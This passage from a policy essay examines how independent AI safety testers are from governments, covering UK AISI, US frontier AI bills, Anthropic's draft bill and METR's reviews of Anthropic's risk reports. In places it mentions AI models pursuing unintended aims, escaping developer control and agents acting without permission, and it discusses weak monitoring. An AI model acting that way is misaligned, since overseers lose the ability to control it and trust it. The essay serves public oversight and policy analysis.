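The conflict of interest also depends on whether the companies being tested are domestic. Japan's regulator examined Japanese power companies, but Britain's AISI mostly examines American developers. A British minister gains little by protecting OpenAI's reputation, except where the government wants OpenAI's investment or free use of its models, as it does for the new biosecurity laboratory. The United States and South Korea are closer to the Japanese case because their testing bodies are in the same country as the companies their governments promote.

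AI also changes faster than the other industries did. Salazar's reorganisation took about 17 months. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double more than four times in that period. If a country waits for an accident before separating its testers from its promoters, AI models will be much more capable by the time it finishes.

Finally, scandals forced all four reforms, and failures in AI testing may cause fewer scandals. A reactor meltdown is obvious, and investigators can usually find its cause. But if a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, nobody may ever trace the attack to the model or to the test that should have caught the problem.

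### The case for keeping testers close

Some people think testers should work closely with those who build AI. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute proposed a British national laboratory called Sentinel, which would build and test advanced models and act as the "brain" of a regulator. The institute argued that regulators would have to do research themselves because nobody yet knew how to control advanced AI. AI testers also lack the kind of established standards that inspectors use to check an aircraft's wing, so they have to develop standards while they test.

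People who have trained a large model know where its weaknesses are likely to be, and they may notice when a developer's explanation doesn't make sense. A laboratory with its own models could also run experiments that no company would allow. The FAA's experience supports part of this argument, since the agency had too few experts of its own and ended up relying on Boeing's.

But Sentinel would have had to test its own models, and it would have seen its competitors' secrets. South Korea came close to this arrangement when the institute that hosts its testers joined a team in the national model competition. Britain adopted only part of the Blair Institute's idea. AISI does research and hires people from leading laboratories, but it doesn't build frontier models for others to use. It could get most of the expertise by training small models for experiments, without having a product to protect.

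Another advantage of being close to political leaders is that they may listen, as Andy Burnham did to the letter from AISI's directors. This is a good reason to give testers direct access to the prime minister or president, but it does not require letting either leader decide what the testers publish.

### Outside assessors for secret tests

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to check classified American tests without making them public. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements restrict work for other customers,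 so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

The final decision would stay with government agencies whose staff have security clearance. The federation compares this to how the government approves cloud computing services, where an outside assessor examines the product and an agency then decides whether to accept it. It admits that adding an assessor would take more time and money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get models early.

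This would help to catch honest mistakes, because the NSA would no longer both set the standard and decide alone which models meet it. It would do less about political pressure, because the research centres rely on the Defense Department for much of their income, and the department wants to use advanced AI. The centres would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the public still wouldn't see the results. Congress could improve the plan by letting the assessors report disagreements to a committee with security clearance.

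### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act released by three House members. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft.

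| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block a release | Stronger ones survive |
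| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Commerce must persuade a court | Overrides some frontier AI laws |

All four would leave testing and promotion under the commerce secretary, who runs the programme to export American AI under a July 2025 executive order. The secretary could therefore be trying to sell a model to a foreign government while deciding whether to block it. The sponsors don't treat the two aims as conflicting. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, he said it would protect Americans and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

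The SAFE AI Act would do the most to give government evaluators access to models. They would test models before companies used them internally and again before public release, and developers would have to meet federal safety standards. The US centre could also require companies to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Developers would find a centre with these powers much harder to ignore, but politicians would also have more reason to control it. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

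The bill would leave stronger state laws in place, which offers some protection against a captured federal regulator. If the commerce secretary ignored a danger, California could still act. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). State officials also want to attract AI companies, but not all of them will share the White House's aims.

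FRONTIER and MONITOR would move the testing itself outside government. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, welcomed the July version of FRONTIER in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Private verifiers would be harder for a minister to control, but they may need to please the companies that hire them.

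The market for private evaluation would also be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. If one evaluator worked equally for all five, upsetting a single customer could cost it a fifth of its income. A public fund financed by a levy on developers could reduce the pressure to please them if the regulator, rather than the developer, chose the evaluator.

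### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposal became public in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said developers would have to test their most powerful models, tell the public what they found and submit to independent evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

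The payment rule would forbid a bonus for a good result, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator the next year. Evaluators could also certify themselves, because the draft sets no standards for them (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

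Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

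Hashim may well be right that the draft is the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government, but courts still have a proper role here. Officials can abuse a testing regime to punish a company they dislike as well as to protect one they favour, and the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic that year. Judges with secure jobs are well placed to stop a purely political ban.

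But the draft goes too far in the other direction. It requires proof of an imminent catastrophe, which testers will rarely have before a release, and it would override state laws, removing another possible check. Congress could instead let the government pause a release for a few weeks based on test evidence, and require a judge's approval to extend the pause. Anthropic has said it would revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

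### A law for AISI

British ministers could make AISI more independent without giving it any power over companies. Parliament could pass an Act that sets out AISI's job, gives its director a fixed term and requires it to publish a summary of each evaluation after the developer has had time to fix dangerous flaws. Ministers could still ask to delay publication on security grounds, but they would have to tell a parliamentary committee.

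A publicly funded body can evidently be independent when the law protects the people who run it. Britain already has an example in economic forecasting. The Treasury pays for the Office for Budget Responsibility, yet the office's forecasts often embarrass the Chancellor. Under a 2011 Act, the Chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The office also has a legal right to the government information it needs, and ministers can't stop it from publishing its forecasts.

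A law would help less with access to models. The Treasury has to give its figures to the forecasters, but Parliament can't easily make an American company hand over a model it hasn't released in Britain. A duty to publish might make some developers less willing to volunteer their models. AISI could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance how long a developer would have to fix a flaw, and by leaving out details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

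### Evaluators outside government

Non-profit evaluators avoid conflicts with ministers. METR, for example, chooses its own leaders, relies mainly on donations and has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still depends on those companies for access.

METR has shown that it can criticise a company that does so. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had given METR material that it did not publish. METR then updated its review to reflect Anthropic's planned changes to the report and published both versions with an explanation of the differences (METR 2026), so readers could see what Anthropic's response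 had changed.

A more important review, by METR, followed on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that people did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

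A government body could hardly have been blunter than METR was, and no minister could stop METR from publishing. But Anthropic invited the review and could decline the next one. A developer with more to hide might never invite one, so the public may not hear about the worst cases, even though METR can criticise the companies that invite it. In September a group of organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Senate in a letter that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

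The White House has moved some way towards this. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose any auditor, some may choose one less strict than METR.

Governments could also copy one of METR's practices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the danger of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. A government could similarly let an outside evaluator with security clearance read its secret test reports and state publicly whether the official summaries leave out anything important. AISI has already asked METR to review its July accident, so a government body can accept this kind of scrutiny. The US centre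 would first have to start publishing summaries again.
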